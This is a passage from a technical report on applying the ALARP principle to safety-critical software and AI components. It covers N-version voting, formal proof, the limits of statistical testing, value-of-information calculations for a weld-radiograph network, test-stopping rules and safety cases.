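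The average version failed about 700 times in a million tests. If three such versions failed independently, the majority would be wrong in about 3 × 0.0007² = 1.5 tests per million, nearly 500 times less often than a single version. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, report that Hatton estimated in 1997, from the same data, that voting among three versions improves reliability by a factor of only 5 to 9.

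This difference matters less in an ALARP comparison than it seems to. Reducing failures by a factor of 5 to 9 means that voting prevents 80 to 89 per cent of them, compared with 99.8 per cent if the versions failed independently. If the same percentages applied to the plant's explosion risk, the owner would have to pay up to about £74,000 to £83,000 for voting at a disproportion factor of 10, compared with £93,000 under independence. Wrongly assuming independence matters much more to an owner who has already bought three versions and wants to claim that the function meets a strict target, because the remaining failure rate could be 50 to 100 times higher than expected.

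Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other programs. The longest version had 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it fails.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same geometry mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

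Voting among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a reduction of 66 per cent. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of that 387. Without it, the average before voting is about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting one program that might have been ruled out by better testing. Voting hardly helped against the common mistake, and the worst group of three still failed 419 times.

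This experiment may change the cost side of the comparison more than the benefit. The usual objection to N-version programming is that three versions cost about three times as much as one. If AI agents can write the extra versions cheaply, an owner will find it harder to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate, even if voting prevents only half of the failures. The owner would still have to pay to check and maintain the versions.

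### Proof and formal analysis

Formal methods can in principle give stronger evidence than any amount of testing, because a proof covers every input. Bishop notes that a proof could support a claim that the software never fails dangerously. But few developers have built systems this way, and a proof doesn't help if the requirements are wrong or the proof tool has a fault.

Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick in which the organisers planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of six car functions. One person reviewed them by hand, another used a commercial checking tool, and a third used a tool based on formal methods. All three found all 48, and the formal tool also found an error that nobody had planted. The formal tool took 60 to 80 per cent less time, and in one case cut the work from 52 hours to 10. Tudor's company makes this tool, so an independent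 repeat would be useful.

A duty holder should use this result for C rather than R. It suggests that formal analysis costs less than manual review, so a duty holder who refused formal analysis because of its price may have to reconsider. The trial cannot show which method would find more errors in a harder case, because every method found every planted error.

Littlewood shows how proof can improve a failure estimate when the safety system has two parts. At Sizewell B, the main protection system had 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to believe a claim of perfection. The backup was much simpler. If engineers can argue that the backup is probably perfect, and that any imperfection in it has nothing to do with when the main system fails, then

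P(both fail) = P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect).

Suppose the plant's shutdown function fails once in 2,000 demands. The owner adds a simple backup, and experts put the chance that its design is imperfect at 1 in 100. If we cautiously assume that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does, the two would fail together at most once in 200,000 demands, leaving aside broken parts. The backup would then remove 99 per cent of the remaining risk of explosion, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the owner would have to pay up to about £92,000 for it. The 1 in 100 is the weakest figure, because it is an expert's degree of belief. If the true figure were 1 in 5, the backup would remove 80 per cent of the risk and the owner would still have to pay up to about £74,000, so quite a large error in the estimate need not change the decision.

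### The limit of statistical testing

Testers can measure a failure rate directly by running the software for long enough. Suppose a function fails at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below λ, testers need a run so long that a function failing at that rate would get through it only 5 per cent of the time:

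e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 / λ.

Showing a rate below 10⁻ˣ per hour therefore takes about 3 × 10ˣ hours without a failure. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, applies this to functions in continuous use, with the following results:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Hours without failure, at 95 per cent confidence | Time on one unit |
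|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years |

Ten thousand units in service could collect the hours needed for SIL 4 in about three and a half years, but by then the developer has sold the product. For 99 per cent confidence, the factor of 3 becomes 4.6. An annex to IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, uses 95 per cent confidence but lists ten times as many hours for each level as the factor of 3 gives, enough to demonstrate the lower end of each band.

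Measuring the effect of a safety measure at SIL 4 would take even longer. If the measure halved a failure rate of 1 in 100 million, testers would need to run one unit for about 68,000 years just to show that the new rate was below 1 in 200 million.

Even these numbers hold only if the test inputs occur as often as they will in use, testers notice every failure, and the chance of failure stays constant. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Testing would not have revealed this dependence, however long it lasted, if nobody had jammed the signal. If testers find a fault and the developer fixes it, Littlewood recommends the cautious course of treating the result as a new program and restarting the count of failure-free hours.

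Daniels and Tudor reject most uses of this method. They give the example of a program that counts its own runs. It works correctly 65,535 times, then fails on the next run because the counter has reached its limit, so a long record of success creates false confidence. Littlewood answers the general objection by arguing that using probability is justified because people do not know when the software will meet an input that triggers a fault.

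The two sides disagree less about simple safety functions. Daniels and Tudor accept that the method may suit an interlock that stores nothing between uses, and Ladkin cites protection functions that return to a fixed starting state as a good example of where it works. The plant's shutdown function could fit both descriptions, so 6,000 simulated demands would be evidence about its failure rate.

Testers can try every possible input to a very small program. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) reports running 320 tests per second on each core of an ordinary computer. A function that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no signals has 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible inputs. At that rate, a 32-core machine could test them all in under four hours.

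Ashmore also explains why even a rough failure rate matters for ALARP. Suppose an accident happens if a software function and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a separate part fails. The backup fails once in 100 times and the separate part once in 100,000. If engineers assume that the software practically never fails, they will spend their money on improving the separate part. But if the software fails once in 100 times, it and the backup will fail together once in 10,000 times, ten times as often as the separate part, so the engineers will have improved the wrong component.

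### Service records and the argument about C

Equipment already in use has run for far more hours than any test. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations*, added up the public figures for some railway signalling equipment that its makers say meets SIL 4. The total was about 710 million hours with no accidents from an unsafe failure. To be cautious, Short assumed that one had happened, which gives a rate of 1.4 accidents per billion hours.

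However, a SIL concerns unsafe failures, and most of these do not cause an accident. Trains in Britain passed about 500 red signals for every accident this caused, counting only cases that could have caused one. Short assumed 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident and estimated a rate between one unsafe failure per 10 million hours and one per million hours, which matches SIL 2. The true rate may be much lower, because the public figures left out many types of equipment. Including rough guesses for some of them lowered the estimate to about one per 100 million hours, on the edge of SIL 4.

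Even with complete data, this record would not show that the extra measures for SIL 4 work. The European railway software standard prescribes the same measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4. Some of the equipment is also older than the standards, although Short argues that its designers already followed similar practices.

The best-known service record in this debate is that of airliners. In October 2018 Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, wrote to the safety engineers' mailing list that he would like to see an ALARP argument for software written in C. The language is widely used but does little to prevent some dangerous mistakes, such as writing data to the wrong part of memory. Daniels (2018), in *A small taste of what we're up against*, answered that more than 25,000 certified jet airliners were in service, many with software in C, and that nobody had ascribed the loss of an airliner in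 passenger service to a software fault.

Ladkin (2018), in *A small taste of what we're up against*, replied that this was true as far as the public knew but could easily have been false, citing two incidents in late 2008 and the Boeing 777 that left Perth in 2005. An Airbus A330 had also crashed on a test flight in 1994, partly because its design removed critical flight information at steep angles. Ladkin added that the claim depends on what people mean by a software fault. If an accident results from behaviour that the requirements left open, some engineers will blame the software and others will say that it did what it should.

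Three days after Daniels's message, a Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed, the first of two to do so. Daniels and Tudor later wrote that its software had implemented the requirements correctly, but that the requirements made it push the nose fully down after a sensor failed. They therefore narrowed the claim about the airliner record to say that no such loss had resulted from software developed to DO-178B failing to implement its requirements. This is a fair defence of C, because a wrong requirement does the same harm in any programming language, but it does little to defend the aircraft, since HSE expects a duty holder to consider the whole system.

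A system can also fail after a long record of safe operation. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes an A330 that landed in Taipei in 2020. All three of its main flight control computers failed almost simultaneously at touchdown, which disabled the spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other failure of this type. By the calculation above, that many cycles without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 2.9 million, so one failure is not very surprising.

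None of this answers Thomas's request. The airliner record is evidence that the risk is low, which limits how much risk any alternative to C could remove. But an ALARP argument must also name the alternatives and compare their costs with their benefits. Suppose the plant's owner is commissioning a new shutdown program, and software mistakes cause half of the remaining risk of explosion. With a disproportion factor of 10, the owner would have to pay up to £23,000 extra to avoid C if SPARK would prevent 50 per cent of those mistakes, and up to £42,000 if it would prevent 90 per cent. Lockheed, which used SPARK on the C-130J, found that programmers wrote it about as fast as ordinary Ada. The owner would therefore probably struggle to justify using C for a short new program.

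Keeping an existing C program with a good record is easier to defend, because rewriting it costs more than choosing a different language at the start and could introduce new mistakes.

### Measures for learned components

A pedestrian detector that misses 1 person in 100 fails often enough for testers to measure improvements directly. To distinguish 10 misses per 1,000 people from 5 per 1,000, they need about 4,700 people in each test, at the usual statistical thresholds. This is much easier than testing for 34,000 years. As before, though, conditions in the yard may differ from those in the test pictures.

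**Detecting unfamiliar inputs.** Developers often test a monitor for unfamiliar inputs by mixing in pictures from another collection. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of the added pictures and 5 per cent of the ordinary ones. The warehouse company cannot assume that the monitor would prevent 80 per cent of the detector's misses, because some of them may occur in pictures that look ordinary. If the detector misses 10 people in 1,000, perhaps only three of them are in pictures that look unfamiliar. The monitor would flag about 2.4 of these three and 0.35 of the other seven, so it would prevent about 28 per cent of the misses. At 10 pictures a second, it would also raise a false alarm about every two seconds, which might make it too annoying to use. A less sensitive setting would reduce the false alarms but catch fewer people.

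**Training for robustness** can improve a detector's performance on disturbed pictures but worsen it on ordinary ones. Suppose the detector misses 40 per cent of people when there is glare on the lens and 1 per cent otherwise, and that robustness training changes these figures to 10 per cent and 1.3 per cent. The training reduces the total number of misses only if glare affects more than about 1 picture in 100. In a yard with less glare than that, it makes the trucks more dangerous. The company therefore needs the developer to report both changes, not only the improvement from 40 to 10 per cent.

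**Redundant models.** Programs written by language models provide some indirect evidence. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues asked 12 models to solve 224 programming problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Of the solutions that passed basic tests, an average of 88 per cent were fully correct. Voting among three solutions raised this to 90 per cent, and voting among five to 91 per cent. These gains were only 43 and 44 per cent of those expected if the solutions had failed independently. When one model wrote all the solutions, the gains were less than 30 per cent of those expected. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The solutions were also more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where safety engineers most need them to differ.

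Most of these models are well behind those of late 2026, and the result is for ordinary programs rather than pedestrian detectors. It still supports the advice in TR 5469 that redundant networks should differ in their training data as well as their software. It also gives the company a reason to measure how often two detectors miss the same person before it pays for both.

Conventional software can supervise an AI system by checking each output and switching to a safe alternative if the output looks wrong. Ashmore and colleagues report a 1985 trial of a similar arrangement for ordinary software, called recovery blocks, on a naval command and control system of about 8,000 lines of code. When a result failed a check, the system went back to a saved state and ran a different version of the code. This dealt adequately with 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74 per cent.

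The company should not apply the 74 per cent figure directly to its trucks, because it depends on how well the check can recognise a wrong answer. This is hard for a pedestrian detector, since the supervisor may be unable to distinguish a picture with a missed person from a picture of an empty yard. A laser scanner avoids the problem by detecting obstacles independently. Suppose it stops the truck for 95 per cent of people in tests, but its beam passes above anyone lying on the ground. If four of the detector's 10 misses are people lying down, the scanner prevents about 5.7 of the 10, or 57 per cent. The company could check this by having people lie down in front of a parked truck, and would learn more from that than from another thousand tests with people standing up.

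### The evidence for each measure

| Measure | Best evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Developing to a stricter level | Disputed C-130J comparison of Levels A and B, which found no significant difference | Whether risk falls as the level rises |
| MC/DC code coverage | Logical examples and the same disputed comparison | How many dangerous faults it finds that cheaper tests miss |
| Safer programming language | C-130J error rates: SPARK a tenth of Ada, Ada a tenth of C | How many of the errors could cause harm, and whether one SPARK program is typical |
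| Formal analysis | Warwick trial: same 48 errors found in 60 to 80 per cent less time | Whether it finds more than a careful review of a harder system |
| Independent versions with voting | Hatton's estimate of 5 to 9 times fewer failures; Ron and colleagues measured 66 per cent fewer | The effect on large programs by professional teams |
| Statistical testing | Direct measurement for modest targets, such as 1 failure in 2,000 demands | Whether the test inputs match those in use; SIL 4 is out of reach before release |
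| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Tests on the company's own pictures | How many dangerous misses involve unfamiliar inputs |
| Training for robustness | Tests on both disturbed and ordinary pictures | How often each disturbance occurs in the yard |
| Redundant models | Indirect: Nogueira and colleagues found less than half of the gain expected from independence in AI-written programs | How often two detectors miss the same person |
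| Supervision by conventional software | Indirect: recovery blocks handled 74 per cent of potential failures in one naval system | Whether the supervisor can recognise the learned component's mistakes |

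## Deciding how much testing to pay for

A duty holder can fill some of these gaps by running its own tests. The warehouse company could photograph thousands of people in its yard, and the owner of the chemical plant could run 6,000 simulated demands on the shutdown function. But money spent on testing could instead buy a fence or a relief valve, and there is always another test to run. Under the ALARP comparison, a company may refuse a measure only if C > D × R × V. The company can't easily work out from this when it may stop testing.

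### Three difficulties

*ALARP and software* (2007), an unsigned blog post, gives three reasons. The first is that a test provides information about a risk but does not reduce it. If the shutdown function passes 6,000 simulated demands, it is as likely to fail as it was before, so R, the risk that the measure removes, is zero. *Interpreting ALARP* (Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, 2013) likewise points out that becoming more confident in an estimate of a risk does not change the risk.

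Developers usually fix the faults that testing finds, which reduces the risk. But the second difficulty is that the owner has to decide whether to pay for the 6,000 demands without knowing whether they will expose a dangerous fault or nothing at all.

The third difficulty is that, according to the post, ALARP assumes that finding out about a risk is cheap and reducing it is expensive, whereas with software, finding the problems is the expensive part and writing the code makes up only 5 to 10 per cent of the cost. The post gives no source for that figure, but if it is roughly right, a company has to spend most of the money before it learns what it has bought.

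Other fields have these problems too. An X-ray of a weld does not make the weld stronger, yet *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rules for storage tanks require X-rays of between 1 and 100 per cent of the welds, depending on the type of weld and the steel. Engineers have long accepted that information can be worth paying for, but they need a way to calculate how much it is worth.

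### The value of information

In decision theory, a test is worth paying for if its result could change what someone does, and its value is the saving they can expect from deciding better.

Suppose a supplier offers the warehouse company a monitor for £30,000. If the monitor works in the yard, it will prevent harm worth £80,000, with the disproportion factor already included. If it doesn't, it will prevent harm worth only £5,000. The company thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of working. Without a test, the expected benefit is 0.4 × £80,000 + 0.6 × £5,000 = £35,000, so the company has to buy it. A trial that showed for certain whether the monitor works would have a 60 per cent chance of saving the company a net £25,000, so the trial is worth up to £15,000. If the monitor cost £4,000, the company should buy it whatever the trial showed, so the trial would be worth nothing.

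In general,

value of information = expected cost of the best choice now − average expected cost of the best choice after the test,

or in symbols,

VoI = minₘ E[Rₘ] − E_z[ minₘ E[Rₘ | z] ]

where m is one of the available options, Rₘ is the cost of choosing it (including the harm it may cause), and z is the result of the test. E means the average over everything that is still uncertain. The only difference between the two terms is the order. In the first, someone chooses an option and then finds out how well it works. In the second, they see the test result and then choose. The value can't be negative, because they can always ignore the result.

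This deals with the first two difficulties fairly well. A test doesn't have to reduce the risk directly, because its value comes from the decision that follows. Nobody needs to know the result in advance, because the formula averages over the possible results. The third difficulty becomes an ordinary comparison between the test's value and its price.

The formula also helps with a dispute over Sizewell B. Even after the experts had agreed on a failure rate for the protection software, some specialists wanted statistical tests to increase confidence in that figure. Nobody had an objective way to decide whether the extra confidence was necessary. Under the formula, the tests were worth paying for only if some plausible result would have led the owner to change the plant or how it was run.

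### A network that reads weld radiographs

Di Francesco and colleagues apply this to a real network. Three of the five authors list HSE as an affiliation, although the paper is research and not HSE guidance. The network looks at radiographs (X-ray pictures) of welds and sorts them into four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (small gas holes) and lack of penetration, where the weld metal does not reach all the way through the joint. The paper reports its answers on 246 test images in a confusion matrix, which sets the true state of each weld against the network's answer. The results were as follows:

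| True state | Images | Classified correctly | Defect passed as sound | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | 77 | 72 | – | 5 (four called porosity, one called cracking) |
| Cracking | 64 | 62 | 2 | None |
| Porosity | 45 | 37 | 7 | 1 (called lack of penetration) |
| Lack of penetration | 60 | 60 | 0 | None |

Defects that the network classifies as sound matter most for safety, because nobody repairs them. It missed two cracks and seven cases of porosity, but no cases of lack of penetration.

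The costs in the example are illustrative. An inspector charges £350 to examine a radiograph. Repairs cost £500 for porosity, £1,000 for cracking and £3,000 for lack of penetration. If nobody repairs a lack of penetration and the weld fails, the failure is minor about three times in four and costs around £50,000. Otherwise it is major and costs £240,000 on average, which makes the overall average £97,500. An unrepaired crack costs half as much and unrepaired porosity a tenth as much.

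Di Francesco and colleagues compare three ways of working. In the manual option, an inspector examines every radiograph and never makes a mistake. In the automated option, the company repairs whatever the network reports, and pays for two repairs if the network names the wrong defect. In the hybrid option, an inspector checks only the welds that the network labels as cracking or lack of penetration. The expected cost per weld comes out as follows:

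| True state | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds because the inspector catches most of the expensive false alarms. But the inspector never sees welds that the network classifies as sound, so the hybrid doesn't catch the defects that the network misses. Manual inspection is therefore cheapest for every kind of defect.

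Nobody knows beforehand which welds are defective, so the best choice for a whole project depends on the proportion of welds that are sound and the proportion with each defect. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid has the lowest expected cost when more than about 84.5 per cent of the welds are sound.

### Two assumptions behind the comparison

The network recognised all 60 welds with lack of penetration, yet the calculation makes automation £1,152 more expensive than manual inspection for this defect. This is because of the prior, the assumption about the network's error rates before seeing the test results.

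Di Francesco and colleagues use a uniform prior, which in effect adds one imaginary weld to each of the four possible answers. With the 60 real welds, that makes 64, including one imaginary miss by the network, so the estimated miss rate is 1 in 64, or about 1.6 per cent. At an average failure cost of £97,500, the imaginary miss adds about £1,520 to the cost of each weld, which is more than the difference in cost between the two options.

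A different prior can reverse the result. If each answer gets a weight of 0.1 imaginary welds instead of 1, the estimated miss rate falls to about 0.17 per cent and automation costs about £3,160, which is less than manual inspection. The cheaper option switches at a weight of roughly 0.22. The test results can't show whether 1 or 0.1 is the better weight.

This does not prove that the network is good enough. After 60 successes, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses fewer than about 5 per cent of these welds, and each percentage point adds nearly £1,000 to the expected cost of a weld. A cautious prior is reasonable for a safety decision, but a duty holder who relies on one should show the results under other priors, and should tell the inspector if the choice of prior decides the outcome. For cracking and porosity, the prior doesn't decide the outcome, because the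 network's actual mistakes are enough to make manual inspection cheaper.

The other assumption is that the inspector makes no mistakes. Di Francesco and colleagues call this unrealistic but use it because it is the hardest standard for the network to beat. An inspector who missed more than about 1.2 per cent of welds with lack of penetration would be more expensive than the network, even with the uniform prior. The comparison is therefore pessimistic about a network that made no mistakes on these welds and optimistic about an inspector whom nobody tested. A company might do better to find out how often its inspectors are wrong before it pays for more tests of the network.

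### What another test is worth

Di Francesco and colleagues then calculate the value of perfect information, which is what a test would be worth if it removed all doubt about the network's error rates. Real tests are worth less, so this sets an upper limit on what a company should pay. For 100 radiographs of welds with lack of penetration, the limit is £5,107, or about £51 a weld. This is the highest limit for any class because the three options have fairly similar costs, so a small change in the miss rate could alter which is cheapest. The limit is zero for sound welds because, although the network makes mistakes on those too, no likely result would change the choice of the hybrid. The paper concludes that testing should go where it could change a decision, which may not be where the uncertainty is greatest.

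The principle is sound, but the £5,107 needs careful interpretation. Manual inspection is already the cheapest option for these welds, so a test would be useful only if it showed that the network is good enough to replace the inspector. A missed weld costs £94,500 more than a repaired one, so a £350 inspection is worth paying for unless the network misses fewer than about 1 weld in 270. If a test showed that it did, the company would save most of the £350, but safety would not improve, because the company would be replacing a perfect inspector with a network that might still miss an occasional weld.

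The sum also seems too high. Recalculating it from the confusion matrix and the average failure cost gives about £3,300. The calculation gives the published figure only if it assumes that the company also learns how much each individual weld's failure would cost, so that it can automate inspection of the welds whose failure would cost little and keep an inspector for the rest. Testing on radiographs wouldn't reveal those costs.

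A realistic test is worth even less. Suppose the company tests the network on 400 more welds with lack of penetration, ignoring cases where it confuses one defect with another. Under the uniform prior, the chance that it misses none of them is about 14 per cent. If it missed none, the estimated miss rate would fall to 1 in 464, and switching to automation would save about £146 a weld. If it missed even one, the company would keep the inspector. The test is therefore worth 0.14 × £146, or about £20, for each weld with lack of penetration in the project. For 100 such welds, it is worth about £2,000.

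If an inspector has to examine each of the 400 test radiographs at £350, the test costs £140,000 and would pay for itself only in a project with about 7,000 or more such welds. It would not be worthwhile for the builder of one pressure vessel, but it might be very good value for a pipeline company that expects to use the network for ten years. It is useful for a duty holder to record this calculation, because an inspector cannot judge from "we tested until the budget ran out" whether the budget was big enough.

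### Where the disproportion factor belongs

Di Francesco and colleagues suggest that model risk, the expected harm from a model's wrong outputs, has reached ALARP when further verification would cost more than the benefits it would bring. This amounts to a disproportion factor of 1, which is lower than British law requires.

The simplest correction would be to multiply the limit by the factor. The £5,107 would become about £15,300 with a factor of 3 and about £51,100 with a factor of 10. But the manual inspections of the 100 welds cost only £35,000, so a company with a factor of 10 would have to pay more for testing than for the inspections that the testing might allow it to stop.

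HSE's factor applies to a safety benefit, so it should not multiply the £5,107, which is the saving on inspections minus repair costs and the cost of extra failures. It makes more sense to multiply the harm by the factor first and then work out the value of the test. The table compares the two methods for 100 welds, assuming that the whole failure cost is harm to people.

| Factor | Published limit × factor | Factor applied to the harm first |
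|---|---|---|
| 1 | £5,107 | About £3,300 |
| 3 | About £15,300 | About £1,100 |
| 10 | About £51,100 | About £340 |

Giving safety more weight makes this test less worth paying for. With a factor of 10, the company could drop the inspector only if the network missed fewer than about 1 weld in 2,800, which a test is unlikely to show.

In other cases a higher factor makes testing more valuable, because it gives more weight to safety and the test might lead to a safer choice. Suppose a different network has a 90 per cent chance of missing no defects of this kind and a 10 per cent chance of missing 1 in 100. With a factor of 1, the expected harm is below the £350 price of an inspection, so the company uses the network alone. A perfect test would protect it from the bad case and is worth about £60 a weld. With a factor of 3, the company would still use the network alone, but the test would be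 worth about £255 a weld.

The factor can also change which option is chosen. Suppose 90 per cent of welds are sound and the three defects are equally common. Using the published costs, the hybrid averages £391 per weld, automation £419 and manual inspection £500, so the paper's rule selects the hybrid. Manual inspection costs about £290 more per weld than the hybrid in inspections and repairs, and prevents about £180 of failure costs on average. The cost is 1.6 times the benefit, which is hard to call grossly disproportionate. With a factor of 3, the company would have to keep manual inspection if about a third or more of the failure cost was harm to people. The paper does not separate injuries from property damage in the failure cost, so we cannot tell which option the law would require. A duty holder who copies the method should separate them at the start.

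### Stopping when the results settle down

Calculating the value of information requires a price for every outcome and a prior for every error rate. *Making an ALARP Decision of Sufficient Testing* (Malekzadeh and Bate, 2014) proposes a rule that requires neither. The rule covers only tests of how long a program takes to respond. Response time can affect safety, since a shutdown function that gives the right answer after the deadline may be useless. When several tasks share a processor, urgent ones interrupt the others, and an unlucky combination of interruptions can delay a low-priority task far longer than usual. Testers want to know the longest possible delay but can only observe the longest one so far.

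The rule has two parts, which testers apply to each task:

1. Record the longest response time so far. If it has not risen for 100 rounds of analysis in a row, go on to the second part.
2. Compare the distribution of response times at this point with the distribution after twice as much testing. If the two are almost identical, the task has settled.

Testing stops when the last task has settled. For the second part, Malekzadeh and Bate sort the times into 250 bins and measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

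D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × log( P(i) / Q(i) )

where P(i) and Q(i) are the shares of response times that fall in bin i. It is zero if the distributions are the same, and the threshold for stopping is 0.000003. The idea is that if neither the record nor the general pattern is changing, more testing of the same kind is unlikely to reveal much.

The rule was tried on 20 simulated systems, comparing the longest time recorded up to the stopping point with the longest in a much longer run. In one example, testing could have stopped after 1,200 units of testing time. The longest time rose only once more, by less than 1 per cent, after 150 times as much testing. Paying for that much extra testing to learn so little would be hard to justify.

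In a less successful case, the rule stopped testing after 432 units with a record response time of 44,210, and the longer run eventually reached 48,204, about 9 per cent higher. Malekzadeh and Bate defend this as reasonable, since the record did not come within 5 per cent of the final value until there had been seven times as much testing. Whether it is reasonable depends on the deadline, which is not part of the rule. The 9 per cent difference is harmless if the task has to finish within 60,000, but if the deadline is 46,000, the testers have passed a system that can miss it. The rule compares testing time with response time and leaves out the harm a late response could do, so it can detect diminishing returns but can't by itself establish that a risk is ALARP.

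The longer run was also a lenient standard. Because the systems were simulated, Malekzadeh and Bate could calculate the true worst case. For one set of 20 tasks, the run they used as their standard fell short of it by up to 34 per cent, and even a simulation that took about a week fell short by up to 32 per cent. They reply that the worst case was extremely unlikely in practice. That may be true, but the argument then depends on a probability that the rule does not estimate.

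Malekzadeh and Bate's follow-up paper, *Improving the Stop-Test Decision When Testing Data are Slow to Converge*, reports that the rule sometimes stopped testing too early. It replaces the divergence with a measure that is more sensitive to small changes. The new measure treats one distribution as piles of earth and the other as holes, and calculates the least work needed to fill the holes. For one low-priority task, when the original rule stopped testing, the longest time observed was 3 per cent below the longest in the long run. The new rule reduced that gap to 0.1 per cent, but needed 23 times as much testing. With a strict threshold, some low-priority tasks never settled. The thresholds were chosen by trial and error, which *Using Design of Experiments to Optimise a Decision of Sufficient Testing*, by Malekzadeh, Bate and Punnekkat, acknowledges as a weakness.

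The plant's owner could still use the stopping rule alongside the value of information, with the value of information setting a limit on spending and the rule showing when one kind of test has stopped producing anything new. Malekzadeh and Bate warn that other techniques may still find something significant, so any money left at that point should probably go on a different kind of test.

### When neither method works

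Both methods fail if the system can go wrong in a way that nobody has thought of. For example, Di Francesco and colleagues mention that pressure vessels are never allowed to have cracks or lack of fusion, a defect in which the weld metal has not bonded properly. But the weld network has no class for lack of fusion. Given such a weld, it can only output one of its four classes, and the confusion matrix contains no information about which. The calculation leaves this defect out, so a test for it would appear to be worth nothing.

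A stopping rule can also miss rare dangers. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a driverless truck meets a dangerous situation once every 1,000 hours on average, and that testers examine the results every hour and stop after 100 rounds with nothing new. There is a 90 per cent chance that the first 100 hours will contain no dangerous situation, so the testers would usually stop before learning anything about the danger.

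The other failure occurs when the test data differ from the conditions of use. The weld radiographs came from an earlier research project. Suppose a company tests the network on 10,000 more radiographs of lack of penetration from the same source and finds that it misses 1 in 1,000. Automation then seems to save about £255 on each of these welds. But if the company's own steel is thicker and the network misses 1 in 100 of these defects in it, automation loses about £595 a weld. Testing on another 10,000 radiographs from the old source would make the company more confident of the saving without revealing the loss.

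A company can avoid part of this problem by running the network alongside its inspectors without acting on the network's answers. It already pays the inspectors, so it avoids most of the £140,000 cost of 400 test welds, and the radiographs come from the right steel and equipment. The inspectors may also find defects that the network has no class for. However, this approach takes time, because if 1 weld in 30 has lack of penetration, the company needs 12,000 welds to collect 400 cases. It also can't count defects that both the inspectors and the network miss.

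Spending more on testing the network is probably a poor way to guard against failures that nobody has listed. The company would do better to pay for a measure that works without knowing the type of defect. For example, a water-pressure test of the finished vessel will burst a weld that is too weak, even if the network passed it and nobody had listed that kind of defect.

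## Going beyond the list and keeping the case up to date

A company can adopt a measure like the water-pressure test only if someone thinks of it. In HSE's five steps, a duty holder looks for further measures and adopts the reasonably practicable ones, but the steps don't specify how far to look or what to write down.

The nuclear industry has had to work this out in detail, because its hazards are large and many of its plants are unlike any other. Its British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), enforces the same ALARP duty as HSE. World Nuclear News reports in *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* that, after a pilot project in 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency found only "limited established relevant good practice" for regulating AI. A nuclear operator that wants to use AI therefore has to go beyond the list almost from the start.

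ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors from October 2025, reduces the test to two questions: what more could the duty holder do, and why shouldn't it? Together with HSE's guidance, it supports the following procedure:

1. Define what the system will do, and where.
2. List the options, including doing the job without AI.
3. Estimate how much each option would reduce the risk, and what it would cost.
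4. Adopt the options that the gross disproportion test requires.
5. Record which options were rejected, and why.
6. Set the dates and events that will reopen the decision.

The results go into the safety case. According to ONR's *Safety cases*, a good safety case leads the reader from claims, through arguments, to evidence. For the warehouse company, a claim might be that a truck stops before it hits anyone who steps into its lane. The argument might be that the detector recognises people from 10 metres away and the truck needs 4 metres to stop. The evidence would be brake tests and trials in the yard. ONR doesn't require a particular layout, but it expects the case to state its assumptions, time limits and weak points.

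### Defining the use and the setting

In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) explain that SACE, their method for autonomous systems, begins with the operating context because hazards depend on it. For example, the same humanoid robot would present different hazards in a retirement home than in a factory. SACE has eight phases. After describing the context, developers identify dangerous scenarios, decide how the system will stay safe in them, and turn those decisions into requirements and a design. They also analyse failures, plan for operation outside the intended setting, and test the result. AMLAS covers the learned components within this case.

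The warehouse company might specify marked lanes, a top speed of 10 kilometres an hour, no visitors and no snow. These limits reduce the risk, so they are safety measures as well as assumptions. But snow can start falling while the trucks are out, so the company must show what a truck will do if that happens, especially if nobody is close enough to take over. Stopping may be safe in a yard lane but dangerous on a railway crossing.

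McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs. Two companies could complete all eight phases and end up with very different amounts of evidence.

### Whether the system needs AI at all

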